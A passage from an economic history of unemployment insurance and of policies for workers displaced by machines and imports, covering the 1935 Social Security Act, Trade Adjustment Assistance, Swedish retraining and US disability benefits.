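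An employer with ten or more workers paid 2 per cent of its payroll into its account until the reserve averaged $55 per employee, then 1 per cent until the average reached $75, and then nothing. After a two-week wait, an unemployed worker could draw between $5 and $10 a week for up to ten weeks. If the account ran out, the employer owed nothing more.

Suppose a factory employs 100 people and pays each $1,200 a year. If it laid no one off, it would finish paying contributions after about four years, with $7,500 in reserve. If it then closed and everyone claimed the maximum benefit of $100, the workers would be owed $10,000 but receive only $7,500.

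Commons and his followers thought that employers could avoid many layoffs if they had to pay for them. Workers' compensation had given firms a financial reason to prevent accidents. But the rules did less to discourage firms from replacing workers with machines than from laying them off temporarily. If the factory laid off ten people for a season and then rehired them, it would have to put $1,000 back into its account. If it permanently replaced them with machines, it would need a reserve for only 90 employees and would have to put back $250.

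Paul Douglas, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that employers could prevent most unemployment. *A Distinctive System* (Baicker, Goldin and Katz, 1998) reports that he helped draft a rival plan for Ohio, with one fund for the whole state and benefits for up to 16 weeks. A pooled fund protected workers better when a firm failed, and Douglas expected the benefits to support spending in a slump. Ohio did not pass the plan before Congress passed the federal law.

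### A federal tax that states could keep

In 1933 unemployment insurance bills passed one house of the legislature in seven states, but none became law. Witte thought the main obstacle everywhere was the fear that employers would lose business to rivals in states without a scheme. If Ohio charged a manufacturer 2.7 per cent of a $100,000 annual payroll, the firm would pay $2,700 a year that a competitor in Indiana would not.

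Congress had solved a similar problem in the 1920s. Florida had abolished its tax on inherited estates, which gave rich people a reason to move there. In 1926 Congress imposed a federal estate tax with a credit for state estate taxes, so moving to Florida no longer saved as much. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1927. Justice Louis Brandeis reportedly suggested to his son-in-law, Paul Raushenbush, that it could be used for unemployment insurance, and Raushenbush helped draft a federal bill in 1934.

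Senator Robert Wagner and Representative David Lewis introduced that bill, but Roosevelt put it aside in favour of a broader plan that would include pensions. In June 1934 he appointed the Committee on Economic Security, under Frances Perkins, the secretary of labour, to prepare the plan. At first, most of the committee's technical advisers wanted a single national scheme, which would have been simpler for workers who moved between states. But they could not agree on its details, and government lawyers doubted that it was constitutional. The committee returned to the tax credit just before Christmas.

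Under the Social Security Act, employers with eight or more workers owed a federal tax that reached 3 per cent of their payroll in 1938. They could subtract what they paid into an approved state unemployment fund, up to 90 per cent of the federal tax. If W is the payroll and S the state contribution, the employer owed Washington:

F = 0.03W − min(S, 0.027W)

For a firm with a payroll of $100,000, the results were:

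| State's policy | Paid to the state | Paid to Washington | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Scheme charging 2.7 per cent | $2,700 | $300 | $3,000 |
| Scheme charging 4 per cent | $4,000 | $300 | $4,300 |

A state could no longer save its employers money by refusing to insure workers. For every $100,000 of payroll, refusing would send Washington $2,700 that could have paid benefits in the state. However, a state that charged employers more than 2.7 per cent of payroll still put them at a disadvantage, so the law discouraged generous schemes.

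Congress also let states charge less to firms with few layoffs, and gave those firms extra federal credit for the contributions they avoided. If the firm in the table paid its state only 1 per cent, its total bill could fall to $1,300. The House had tried to remove this provision because states might use it to undercut one another again, but the Senate restored it.

The timing of state laws supports Witte's view that competition had been the main obstacle. New York, New Hampshire, California and Massachusetts all passed lasting laws between April and August 1935, once they expected the federal tax. Within a few years every state had a scheme. Some of these states might have passed a law anyway, but only Wisconsin had passed one in the previous three years.

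### Farm workers and domestic servants

The administration's original bill covered farm workers and domestic servants, but Congress excluded both groups from unemployment insurance, along with public employees and some others. According to Rodems and Shaefer's *Left Out*, the farm and domestic exclusions affected 15.5 million of the country's 48.8 million workers, including 65 per cent of Black workers and 27 per cent of white workers, although about three-quarters of those excluded were white. The civil rights lawyer Charles Houston, quoted in SAMHSA's *Charles H. Houston and the New Deal Exclusion*, compared the Act to a sieve with "holes just big enough for the majority of Negroes to fall through".

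Many scholars, including the political scientist Ira Katznelson, argue that Southern Democrats wanted to exclude Black workers from unemployment insurance without mentioning race. Southerners chaired many of the important committees, and Southern employers feared that people with benefits would refuse low-paid work. Rodems and Shaefer object that Southern senators did not all want the exclusions. Tom Connally of Texas, for example, complained that farm workers would pay for the scheme through higher prices and get nothing back. Southern Democrats voted together against Northern Democrats only nine times between 1933 and 1949.

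That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the nine votes blocked anti-lynching bills, and others concerned discrimination or wages on relief projects. Southerners united when they saw a threat to the racial order or to cheap labour, and they had no reason to unite against an unemployment bill that already left out most Black workers. The number of white workers excluded does not rule out a racial motive either, since planters could gain from keeping both Black and white workers dependent on farm wages.

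Officials at the time said they excluded agricultural and domestic workers because collecting contributions from millions of small employers would be too difficult. DeWitt (2010), in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*, rejects the view that racial bias explains the exclusions. Abraham Epstein, a leading campaigner for social insurance, begged the House committee not to "ruin this legislation by overdoing it at first". But the difficulty could be overcome. Two foreign experts proposed that employers buy stamps at the post office and stick them in each worker's book, and Britain extended insurance to farm workers in 1936.

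Rodems and Shaefer think the Americans were mainly following other countries when they excluded farm and domestic workers. None of the earlier compulsory schemes they examined had covered both groups at the start, and Witte and his colleagues had studied these schemes closely. Copying explains where the experts got the idea better than it explains why Congress agreed. The British had excluded these jobs because they considered them too secure to need insurance, whereas the Americans considered them too unstable to insure.

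These explanations are compatible, since a planter, a tax official and an insurance expert could all support the same clause for different reasons. The exclusions lasted until Congress changed the law in 1976. The sharecroppers whom landlords evicted in the 1930s therefore could not claim benefits, and neither could most of the farm workers whom machines replaced over the next three decades.

### Empty relief funds and angry voters

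The collapse of local relief explains the federal relief programme of 1933 better than it explains unemployment insurance, which did not help the destitute quickly. The Committee on Economic Security acknowledged that insurance would not directly help people who were already unemployed until they found work again. It offered insurance as protection against future slumps. It estimated that a national scheme begun in 1922 would have had $2 billion in reserve in 1929, but would have spent it in little more than a year.

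The order in which states passed unemployment insurance doesn't match the severity of their downturns either. Amenta, Clemens and colleagues (1987) compare Wisconsin, New York, Massachusetts, Ohio and Illinois in *The Political Origins of Unemployment Insurance in Five American States*. Wisconsin had the steepest fall in manufacturing and legislated first, but Illinois had the next steepest and legislated last, while New York had the mildest and legislated second. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance's Roots Lie in Ninth District*, severe unemployment could even make a law harder to pass, because no insurance plan seemed adequate when one worker in four was out of a job.

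The cost of relief probably mattered more for Roosevelt's timing. In January 1935 he told Congress that the federal government "must and shall quit this business of relief", and insurance was a way to reduce the need for relief later.

Popular pressure is a more plausible cause, but it did not come mainly from protests by the unemployed. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Reducing Unemployment* (1982) describes most of them as politically passive and demoralised. In 1932 some 8,000 war veterans gathered at the Capitol to demand early payment of a bonus. When the Senate refused, they sang "America" and went back to their camp. There were enough protests to alarm politicians, but a law shaped by fear of the unemployed should have given them something immediately, and the 1935 insurance law did not.

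Elections mattered more, although winning one did not by itself produce a law. In 1932 the Democrats promised "unemployment insurance under state laws" and won large majorities, but Roosevelt paid little attention to the promise in his first months and let the 1934 bill die. By 1935 he also faced popular movements such as Francis Townsend's campaign for generous old-age pensions. Witte recalled that the House was more interested in pensions than in unemployment insurance. The House passed the combined bill by 371 votes to 33 and the Senate by 76 to 6, with little dispute over its unemployment provisions.

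Organised labour does not explain the timing well. Under power-resources theory, stronger unions should bring earlier and better protection, but the largest American union federation opposed insurance until late 1932. Its change of position removed an obstacle, and its president, William Green, supported the federal bill of 1934. The large growth in union membership came later in the decade.

### The experts from Wisconsin

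The sociologists Ann Shola Orloff and Theda Skocpol attribute America's late start to its weak public administration. In the early twentieth century, many reformers associated public spending with political machines that rewarded their supporters, and the country had fewer trained civil servants than Britain to design and run a new scheme. If Orloff and Skocpol are right, insurance should have come first where officials had the necessary skills, and those officials' ideas should have shaped the law.

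Wisconsin fits this well. Commons had helped create an industrial commission there that brought together officials, academics, employers and unions. Several people who had worked on the state's policies then went to Washington, including Witte, Raushenbush and Arthur Altmeyer, who chaired the committee's technical board. Evelyn Burns, an economist on the staff, later complained that the plan had to fit a framework the "Wisconsin boys" had already made.

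But expertise explains the design of the laws better than their timing. The same experts had been trying to pass a law since 1921, and Wisconsin's administration did not suddenly improve in 1932, so it cannot explain why the bill passed that year. The experts also disagreed with one another, and New York chose a pooled fund instead of Wisconsin's employer accounts.

Unemployment insurance also became state-run partly by chance. Baicker and colleagues suspect that a law passed even a year or two later might have created a national scheme, because the Supreme Court began to accept broader federal powers in 1937. They think the country would eventually have adopted some unemployment insurance even without the Depression, though this is impossible to test.

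### Did employers want the law?

The political scientist Peter Swenson argues that some employers had good reasons to support New Deal social insurance. Firms that paid high wages or offered their own benefits were losing business to cheaper competitors, and a compulsory scheme would raise those competitors' costs. Swenson says reformers expected these employers to accept the law once it was in place, even if they did not campaign for it.

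Some employers supported unemployment insurance. Gerald Swope, the head of General Electric, urged Green to support a scheme to which workers would also contribute. About half a dozen employers with voluntary plans testified for the 1934 bill. By then, Wisconsin firms had a particularly clear interest in a federal tax, because their state was about to charge them for insurance while their competitors elsewhere paid nothing.

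Swenson's critics reply that employers could accept a law without wanting it. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that the Depression had weakened business politically, so employers supported moderate bills for fear of worse ones. One alternative before Congress in 1935 was the Lundeen bill, which would have supported all the unemployed from general taxation. Hacker and Pierson also emphasise that firms have more influence over states, which fear losing them, than over the national government. The tax credit reduced firms' influence over states.

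The record before 1935 favours the critics. If many employers had wanted compulsory insurance, other states besides Wisconsin would probably have passed it, and Wisconsin's employers would probably have supported Groves's bill. Instead, they dropped their opposition only after the law was working. The few employers who wanted a law made it easier for Congress to act, and the concessions to firms with steady employment made the law easier for other employers to accept, but this is not enough to make employers its main cause.

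### When unemployment became a common risk

The political scientist Philipp Rehm emphasises how the risk of unemployment was distributed among workers. Suppose two states each expect 20 per cent of their workers to lose their jobs. In one, nearly everyone faces a risk close to 20 per cent. In the other, half the workers face a risk of 35 per cent and the other half only 5 per cent. Rehm would expect the first state to adopt insurance sooner, because few of its workers feel safe enough to object to paying for others.

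Rehm tested this by comparing when American states passed their laws between 1932 and 1937, and found that states where more people faced a high risk of unemployment tended to act earlier. The evidence from Amenta and colleagues' five states does not directly contradict this finding, because a fall in manufacturing measures the depth of a slump rather than how many different kinds of workers felt threatened.

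The timing of state laws is an imperfect test, however. Only five of the lasting laws came before the federal Act, and from 1936 the new tax gave every other state a reason to pass one quickly. Many legislatures also met only every other year, and just nine held regular sessions in 1934, so a state could be late because its legislature was not in session. Rehm (2016), in *Risk Pools and Social Policy Adoption*, accepts that no simple model fits the whole history of social insurance.

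The spread of unemployment risk to more people is still the best explanation of why old opponents changed their minds after 1929. It explains the revolt inside the AFL and why Wisconsin passed a law in 1932 after ten years of refusals. *Crises and Social Policy* (2016), another chapter of Rehm's book, treats the Depression as the main reason for the federal Act as well.

The Depression created the demand for unemployment insurance, but other conditions made it possible to pass a law that states had been afraid to pass on their own. American unemployment was also very high in the 1890s, but no country then had a national scheme for reformers to copy, and fewer Americans depended on urban wages. By 1935, reformers had foreign schemes to study, a draft law from Wisconsin, a tax device that the Supreme Court had approved, and a president with large majorities in Congress.

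### What the drafters planned for displaced workers

Fear of machines seems to have played only a small part in the design of unemployment insurance. The clearest warnings about machines came from unions that did not yet want insurance. Labour testimony to Congress in *Unemployment in the United States* described losing a job as bad but losing a trade as "a catastrophe", because it made a lifetime's skill worthless. In 1930 the AFL still rejected unemployment insurance and wanted shorter hours instead. Worry about machines contributed more to that campaign and to Black's thirty-hour bill than to the 1935 law.

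The Committee on Economic Security based its case on the Depression, the growth of cities and workers' dependence on wages. It calculated that unemployment among industrial workers had averaged about 8 per cent even from 1922 to 1929, but it did not estimate how much of this machines had caused. Its insurance plan was for people "ordinarily steadily employed" who would probably return to their old jobs or find new ones soon.

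The financing also favoured short benefits. The committee's actuaries calculated how long a fund could pay half the normal wage after a four-week wait. With a 3 per cent contribution, it could pay for 15 weeks if future unemployment resembled that of 1922 to 1930, but for only 10 if there were also slumps like that of 1931 to 1933. A 5 per cent contribution, the rate in the 1934 bill, would have paid for 38 weeks in the first case and 21 in the second. The committee chose 3 per cent and advised states not to pay for more than about 16 weeks. It also wanted to avoid mixing insurance with relief for the long-term unemployed, as Britain had done.

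The committee had a separate plan for workers who were still unemployed when their benefits ran out. It wanted to give them public jobs without a means test, as long as they depended on their own earnings and no one else in the household had such a job. It also recommended public work in prosperous years for "stranded communities" and declining industries. Public work would have helped many people displaced by machines, whatever the committee thought had caused their unemployment.

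Congress did not create a lasting system of work relief. Roosevelt opposed Harry Hopkins's proposal for one because he thought it would become a permanent dole, and the Social Security Act did not provide for retraining. A worker whose trade had disappeared could now claim benefits as a right, but usually for only a few months, and had no right to a job after that.

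## How workers whose jobs disappeared for good fared after 1945

Unemployment insurance kept growing after the war. By 1977 it covered about 97 per cent of American employees, and claimants could typically draw benefits for about 24 weeks, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. The commission distinguishes people who only need an income until they return to work from those who must first learn a new skill, move or wait for employers to come to their area. Unemployment insurance gave both groups the same kind of help, a temporary weekly payment.

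Suppose two people who each earn $1,000 a week are laid off in a state that pays unemployment benefits of half the wage for up to 26 weeks. One returns to the same job after ten weeks. The other's occupation has disappeared, and after 40 weeks he takes a job that pays $750 a week.

| Over ten years | Temporary layoff | Lost occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost while out of work | $10,000 | $40,000 |
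| Earnings lost to lower pay | $0 | $120,000 |
| Benefits received | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| Share of the loss replaced | 50 per cent | 8 per cent |

The rules for extending benefits don't help these workers much either. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a few for only 12. A permanent federal-state programme can add 13 to 20 weeks, but only where unemployment is high. Congress has temporarily lengthened benefits nine times, always in response to a recession or crisis. Someone whose trade disappears during a boom therefore gets only the regular state benefit, however long it takes to learn another trade. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that a bill Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 because of fears about AI would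 again tie longer benefits to the unemployment rate.

### What displaced workers lose

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employer. Using earnings records from 1974 to 1986, they compared people who left firms during mass layoffs with similar people who kept their jobs. Several years after leaving, the displaced workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

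Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later used national records to estimate how much men lost in earnings over the twenty years after a mass layoff. Even men laid off when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings. Those laid off when it was above 8 per cent lost twice as much, 2.8 years' earnings.

Both studies include jobs lost to imports, bad management and falling demand. To isolate the effect of technology, Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's skill requirements had changed. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use their old skills.

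### The automation debate

By the 1950s, Americans were arguing about workers whose jobs had disappeared for good. The word "automation" probably came from Delmar Harder, a Ford vice-president who asked his engineers for more automation in 1946. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose work on control systems had helped make automation possible, was warning union and business leaders about its dangers, according to Bunk. Congress held hearings on automation in 1955, just after employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 per cent in seven years.

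The debate became more urgent when unemployment averaged about 6 per cent from 1958 to 1963. Most economists blamed weak spending and recommended tax cuts. Others, known as structuralists, thought the economy itself had changed. The labour economist Charles Killingsworth argued that automation produced a shortage of highly skilled workers and a surplus of unskilled ones. He expected extra spending to raise wages and prices in the scarce occupations before it reached the unemployed. An article in Commentary added that cars, steel and clothing were mature industries whose sales were unlikely to grow enough to replace the jobs they had cut. Bessen later gave a similar explanation for the fall in textile employment.

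Congress cut taxes in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4 per cent early that year to about 4 per cent two years later, although productivity was still rising. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the later part of the fall. The fall is strong evidence that automation had not caused most of the unemployment. It is less informative about former coal miners, because the national rate can fall while a mining town stays poor.

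### Aid for places and training for people

The structuralists did better in Congress than among economists. In 1955 Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, who had helped draft Ohio's unemployment insurance plan, proposed federal aid for areas with long-lasting unemployment. He had seen such areas while campaigning the year before. President Eisenhower vetoed bills for this aid twice, but President Kennedy signed the Area Redevelopment Act in May 1961. It authorised $394.5 million, mainly for loans to businesses and for public facilities such as water systems.

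The act's stated aim was creating new jobs rather than "merely transferring jobs" between areas (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 87-27*, 1961). But to win votes from the South, its sponsors had added about 300 poor rural counties to the programme, which spread a small budget thinly. Congress ended the programme in 1965 and gave similar work to a new agency, the Economic Development Administration.

Paying people to leave depressed areas was much less popular than factory loans. One congressman asked whether he was supposed to vote for money "to help my constituents to move to some other district". Moving grants sent voters out of a member's district, while a factory loan gave the member something to show voters at the next election.

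The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 responded more directly to job loss from machines. It aimed to retrain thousands of people who had lost work to automation, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a Labor Department history. But as unemployment fell, officials gave more of the training places to young people and the poor, many of whom had never had a secure trade.

The economist Orley Ashenfelter compared the earnings of people who began classroom training under the act in 1964 with those of a large sample of other workers. Training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, but the gain roughly halved within five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no sign of decline. The estimates are uncertain because trainees' earnings had dipped just before they enrolled, and some trainees' earnings would probably have recovered without training.

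In a later paper, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied longer courses taken by displaced workers in Washington State. A year at a community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women, and technical courses raised them more. If a man's weekly pay has fallen from $1,000 to $750, a 9 per cent rise brings it to about $818. The course is worthwhile, but it recovers little more than a quarter of his loss.

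### The automation commission

In March 1964 President Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on automation. He wrote in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964) that progress must not impose "too great a hardship on individual workers". The commission's 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that machines were causing mass unemployment. Output per hour had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent in earlier decades, and the labour force was about to grow by 1.9 per cent a year. If working hours stayed the same, output would have to grow by about 5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. The commission thought the government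 could achieve this with the right taxes and spending. It believed that economic growth determined how many people were unemployed and for how long, though technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs.

The commission still thought displaced workers needed much more help. American unemployment benefits averaged about 35 per cent of former earnings, but more than half in most of the Western European countries it examined. It wanted higher and longer benefits, especially for people who had worked steadily for years and then become "permanent victims of economic or technological change". Several of its other proposals went well beyond unemployment insurance.

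| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500,000 public jobs for people who could not find work | Congress funded temporary public jobs from 1971 and ended them in the early 1980s |
| A minimum income for families | The House passed President Nixon's version in 1970, but the Senate did not |
| Fourteen years of free public education | Not adopted nationally |
| A permanent federal programme for the long-term unemployed | Congress added extra weeks of benefit in 1970, but only for periods of high unemployment |
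| Permanent moving grants for families in declining areas | No general programme followed |

The commission reported at a bad time, in February 1966, when employers were hiring and officials had begun to worry about inflation. Its main finding also made its proposals seem less urgent, since a government that could prevent mass unemployment by managing demand had less reason to fear automation. The public jobs of the 1970s exceeded the commission's target for a time, but Congress expanded them mainly to fight recessions, and they were temporary, like the New Deal's work relief.

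### Workers displaced by imports

The United States built its longest-lasting adjustment programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports rather than to new technology. In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed federal help for these workers, but the presidential commission on which he sat voted the idea down by 16 to 1. Kennedy took it up, and in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to win support for lower tariffs. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the programme, combined with unemployment insurance, could pay up to 75 per cent of a worker's former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during free training.

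To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials interpreted this so strictly that they approved no applications until November 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and approval rates fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent over the next two years. Union members called the programme "burial insurance". It stopped accepting new workers in 2022.

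A machinist who lost a job to imported parts could qualify, but one replaced by a computer-controlled lathe could not, although both might need the same retraining. Deciding whether imports had mattered enough also caused delays, because many job losses have several causes.

Early evaluations of the programme were discouraging. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not taken part. After four years the participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had lost income while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But four years may be too short to see the full return on training, and many participants finished their courses during the Great Recession.

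The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers over many years by using an element of chance in how applications were approved. Some government investigators approved far more applications from the same industry than others did, so whether a group of workers qualified depended partly on who read its application. Those who got help and retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while studying but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short. Hyman's method is more convincing than Mathematica's because it does not rely on finding people who resemble those who chose to enrol, but it measures the effect only on workers whose cases were close enough for investigators to disagree about.

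The programme also reached too few people. Trade with China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early and middle 2000s. From 2004 to 2006, only about 130,000 workers a year qualified for assistance, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

Assistance seemed to soften opposition to trade, as Frey would expect. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses to foreign competition reduced President George W. Bush's vote in 2004, and did so more where officials had rejected more workers' applications for assistance. This suggests that failing to deliver promised help may do more political harm than the average benefit would imply.

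### Sweden's movers and Britain's lump sums

Sweden made helping workers move to new jobs part of its economic policy. In 1951 Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at the main trade union federation, proposed that unions should demand the same wage for the same work, however profitable the employer was. Suppose a modern mill can afford to pay 12 kronor an hour and an old one only 8. A common wage of 10 kronor would close the old mill and leave the modern one with money to expand. The state's Labour Market Board would then retrain the workers from the old mill, find them jobs and pay for them to move.

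The unions were therefore asking for changes that would eliminate some of their own members' jobs, in return for help in finding better ones. Many of the new jobs were in the south, and some northerners resented this. They joked that the board's initials, AMS, stood for *alla måste söderut*, "everyone must go south".

Swedish workers seem to lose less in earnings than others when their jobs disappear. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared records from seven European countries, using the same definition of job loss for each. Earnings losses were smallest in Sweden and Denmark, and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Countries that used more training and job placement tended to have smaller losses, though seven countries are too few to prove that these policies were the reason.

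A study by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues deals more directly with vanished trades. They followed Swedes who had worked in occupations that later shrank, usually because of technology. Between 1986 and 2013, these workers earned 2 to 5 per cent less in total than similar workers in other occupations, and the lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more. These losses are small compared with those in Pennsylvania, partly because many of the Swedes were never laid off. Some, like the English bootmakers, could stay in their occupation as it shrank.

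Sweden's approach worked less well when there were few jobs to move people into. During the severe slump of the 1990s, the government put huge numbers of people into training, and most evaluations found that the training did little to help them find work. The United States has relied much less on such policies. According to Brookings, it spends a smaller share of its national income on training and job matching than nearly every other industrialised country, and less than half the share it spent in 1985.

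Britain compensated workers under the Redundancy Payments Act of 1965. People with at least two years' service received a lump sum if their employer closed or needed fewer people for their kind of work, and they kept it even if they started a new job the next day. The sum was half a week's pay for each year of service up to the age of 21, a week's pay for each year from 22 to 40, and a week and a half's pay for each year after that. A man of 50 with twenty years' service and a wage of £20 a week received £490.

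This was the closest any of these countries came to paying workers for the loss of the job itself. It resembled the dismissal wage Slichter had wanted, but employers could recover most of the cost from a fund they all paid into, so it did less to discourage them from replacing people with machines. If the man's next job paid a quarter less, £490 would make up the difference for just under two years.

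### India's reserved cloth

By the 1950s most rich countries had unemployment insurance and few of the old limits on machines, but India restricted its mills to protect hand weavers. In 1950 its government reserved certain kinds of cloth, including some saris and dhotis, for handlooms. It soon taxed mill-made cloth to support hand weavers, and in 1956 it stopped the mills from adding looms. A 1985 law gave the reservations a stronger legal basis, and a shorter list of reserved articles is still in force.

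India had no general unemployment insurance in 1950, which fits the idea that governments limit machines when they cannot support the people displaced. But insurance would not have suited most hand weavers, who worked at home with their families and so had no employer to pay contributions and no clear date on which they became unemployed. Like Britain's hand-loom weavers, they were more likely to work longer hours for less money.

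The policy preserved more work for handloom weavers than their British counterparts had kept, but it did not stop mechanisation. Small workshops with power looms escaped many of the rules that applied to the mills, and often wove the reserved cloth illegally. These looms increased from about 24,000 in 1951 to more than a million in the 1990s. Official censuses counted about 6.5 million handloom workers in the mid-1990s and 3.5 million in 2019–20.

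Evidence from other countries also suggests that governments did not simply replace limits on machinery with unemployment insurance. Britain repealed its restrictions on woollen machinery in 1809, a century before it insured anyone against unemployment. Germany had unemployment insurance throughout the years when it banned cigar machines.

### Disability benefits and early retirement

In the United States, many people whose trades had disappeared ended up in programmes designed for the sick and the old. One was disability insurance, which Vickers and Ziebarth trace to the Social Security Act of 1935, although Congress did not create it until 1956. At first it paid only disabled workers aged 50 or over.

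Disability insurance came to absorb displaced workers because officials consider an applicant's age, education and experience as well as health. A 55-year-old steelworker with a bad back and little schooling may qualify because he could not realistically learn a desk job, while a younger graduate with the same injury would not. The steelworker may carry on despite the pain while the mill is open, but when it closes, his injury can rule out every job otherwise open to him.

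The number of workers receiving disability benefits rose from 2.6 million in 1984 to 5.3 million in 2001 and nearly 9 million in 2014. David Autor and Mark Duggan attribute the growth up to 2001 to easier rules, benefits that had risen relative to low wages, and falling demand for less skilled workers. They estimate that these changes doubled the rate at which displaced high-school dropouts left the labour force and lowered the official unemployment rate by half a percentage point. But the workforce was also ageing, and more women had worked long enough to qualify, so lost factory jobs account for only part of the increase.

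Coal provides a clearer test, because its price affects miners' jobs but has no obvious effect on their health. Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders compared counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia during the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust that followed. Disability payments moved in the opposite direction to local earnings, and they responded much more to lasting changes than to temporary ones. People were apparently using disability benefits to cope with lasting job loss, which unemployment insurance handled badly.

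The evidence does not show that most recipients could have worked. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used differences between strict and lenient disability examiners to estimate how the benefit affected employment, much as Hyman did with trade investigators. For about 23 per cent of applicants, the decision depended on which examiner handled the case. Among them, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit.

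Some displaced workers also retired early. In 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to let men claim Social Security pensions at 62 instead of 65, partly to help older men who could not find work in the recession. Men who claimed at 62 received a pension one-fifth smaller for life. The share of men aged 55 to 64 who were working or looking for work fell from 87 per cent in 1960 to 68 per cent in 1990, but this fall includes many who chose to stop working because pensions had improved. Some unions also bargained for early retirement. In 1960 longshoremen on the Pacific coast let employers mechanise the docks in return for a fund that protected their pay and helped older men to retire.

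David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas between 1990 and 2007 to measure how much each government programme contributed when Chinese imports hit American manufacturing. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual government payments rose by about $58 per person.

| Programme | Increase per person |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Social Security pensions | $10.00 |
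| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |

Pensions and disability insurance together paid out about 80 times as much as the programme Congress had created for workers who lost their jobs to imports. People have much the same choices after a factory closes, whether the cause is imports or new machines. This reliance on passive support had a serious drawback. Disability insurance provided a secure income only if people did little or no paid work, so few recipients ever returned to a job.

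### How much the system cushioned

Critics of the system draw some of their best evidence from the same study. In the areas it covered, household earnings fell by about $549 a year for each working-age adult, and the extra payments replaced only about a tenth of that loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people it was meant for, and retraining rarely restored a worker's old wage.

But lost earnings alone understate what unemployment insurance did, because a family's living standards can fall by less than its wages. Jonathan Gruber compared American families' spending on food from 1968 to 1987 under more and less generous state benefits. When the head of a household became unemployed, spending on food fell by 6.8 per cent on average. Gruber estimated that it would have fallen by about 22 per cent without unemployment insurance, and a Manchester weaver's family in 1837 had no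 right to comparable protection.

Unemployment benefits also seem to have helped workers when machines replaced jobs. In American local labour markets that adopted more robots between 2000 and 2007, wages fell less where unemployment insurance was more generous, particularly for workers without a degree. One likely reason is that people with some income could wait for a better job.

The most promising results come from wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over, up to a total of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below that age. Eligibility made workers between 8 and 17 per cent more likely to have a job over the first two years, and raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000. They calculate that the government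 recovered its costs through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits. Unlike unemployment insurance, wage insurance helped with the loss that continues after a person finds work, but only a small number of older workers could get it.

Most people lost their protection when their weekly benefit ended. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to follow American families through unemployment. Spending fell by about 6 per cent when the benefits began and then declined slowly. When the benefits ran out, it dropped by another 12 per cent within a month, even though the families knew the date in advance.

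## How long governments have taken to respond

Help for displaced workers can also come too late. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, but officials approved no applications until 1969. The table divides the wait in each main episode into recognition, decision and delivery lags, counted in calendar years. A dash means no law to help the workers followed.

| Episode | Starting event | Official acknowledgement | Decision | First help | Lags |
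|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ribbon weavers | New loom appears, about 1600 | Reasons given for the limits of 1623 | Limits on the loom, 1623 | 1623 | 23, 0, 0 |
| British hand spinners | Machines spread, about 1770 | Parliamentary inquiry, 1780 | – | – | 10, –, – |
| English cloth finishers | Gig mills on fine cloth, 1790s | Commons committee, 1806 | – | – | 7 to 16, –, – |
| English farm labourers | Threshing machines spread faster, 1810 | Magistrates' notices, 1830 | – | – | 20, –, – |
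| British hand-loom weavers | Power looms spread, about 1820 | Emigration committee, 1827 | – | – | 7, –, – |
| British unemployed | Slump of 1884 | Chamberlain's appeal to towns, 1886 | National Insurance Act, 1911 | Benefits, 1913 | 2, 25, 2 |
| British ex-soldiers and munitions workers | Armistice, November 1918 | Same month | Out-of-work donation, same month | 1918 | 0, 0, 0 |
| American unemployed (relief) | Crash of 1929 | Congressional hearing, 1930 | Emergency Relief Act, 1933 | 1933 | 1, 3, 0 |
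| American unemployed (insurance) | Crash of 1929 | Congressional hearing, 1930 | Social Security Act, 1935 | Benefits in most states, 1938 | 1, 5, 3 |
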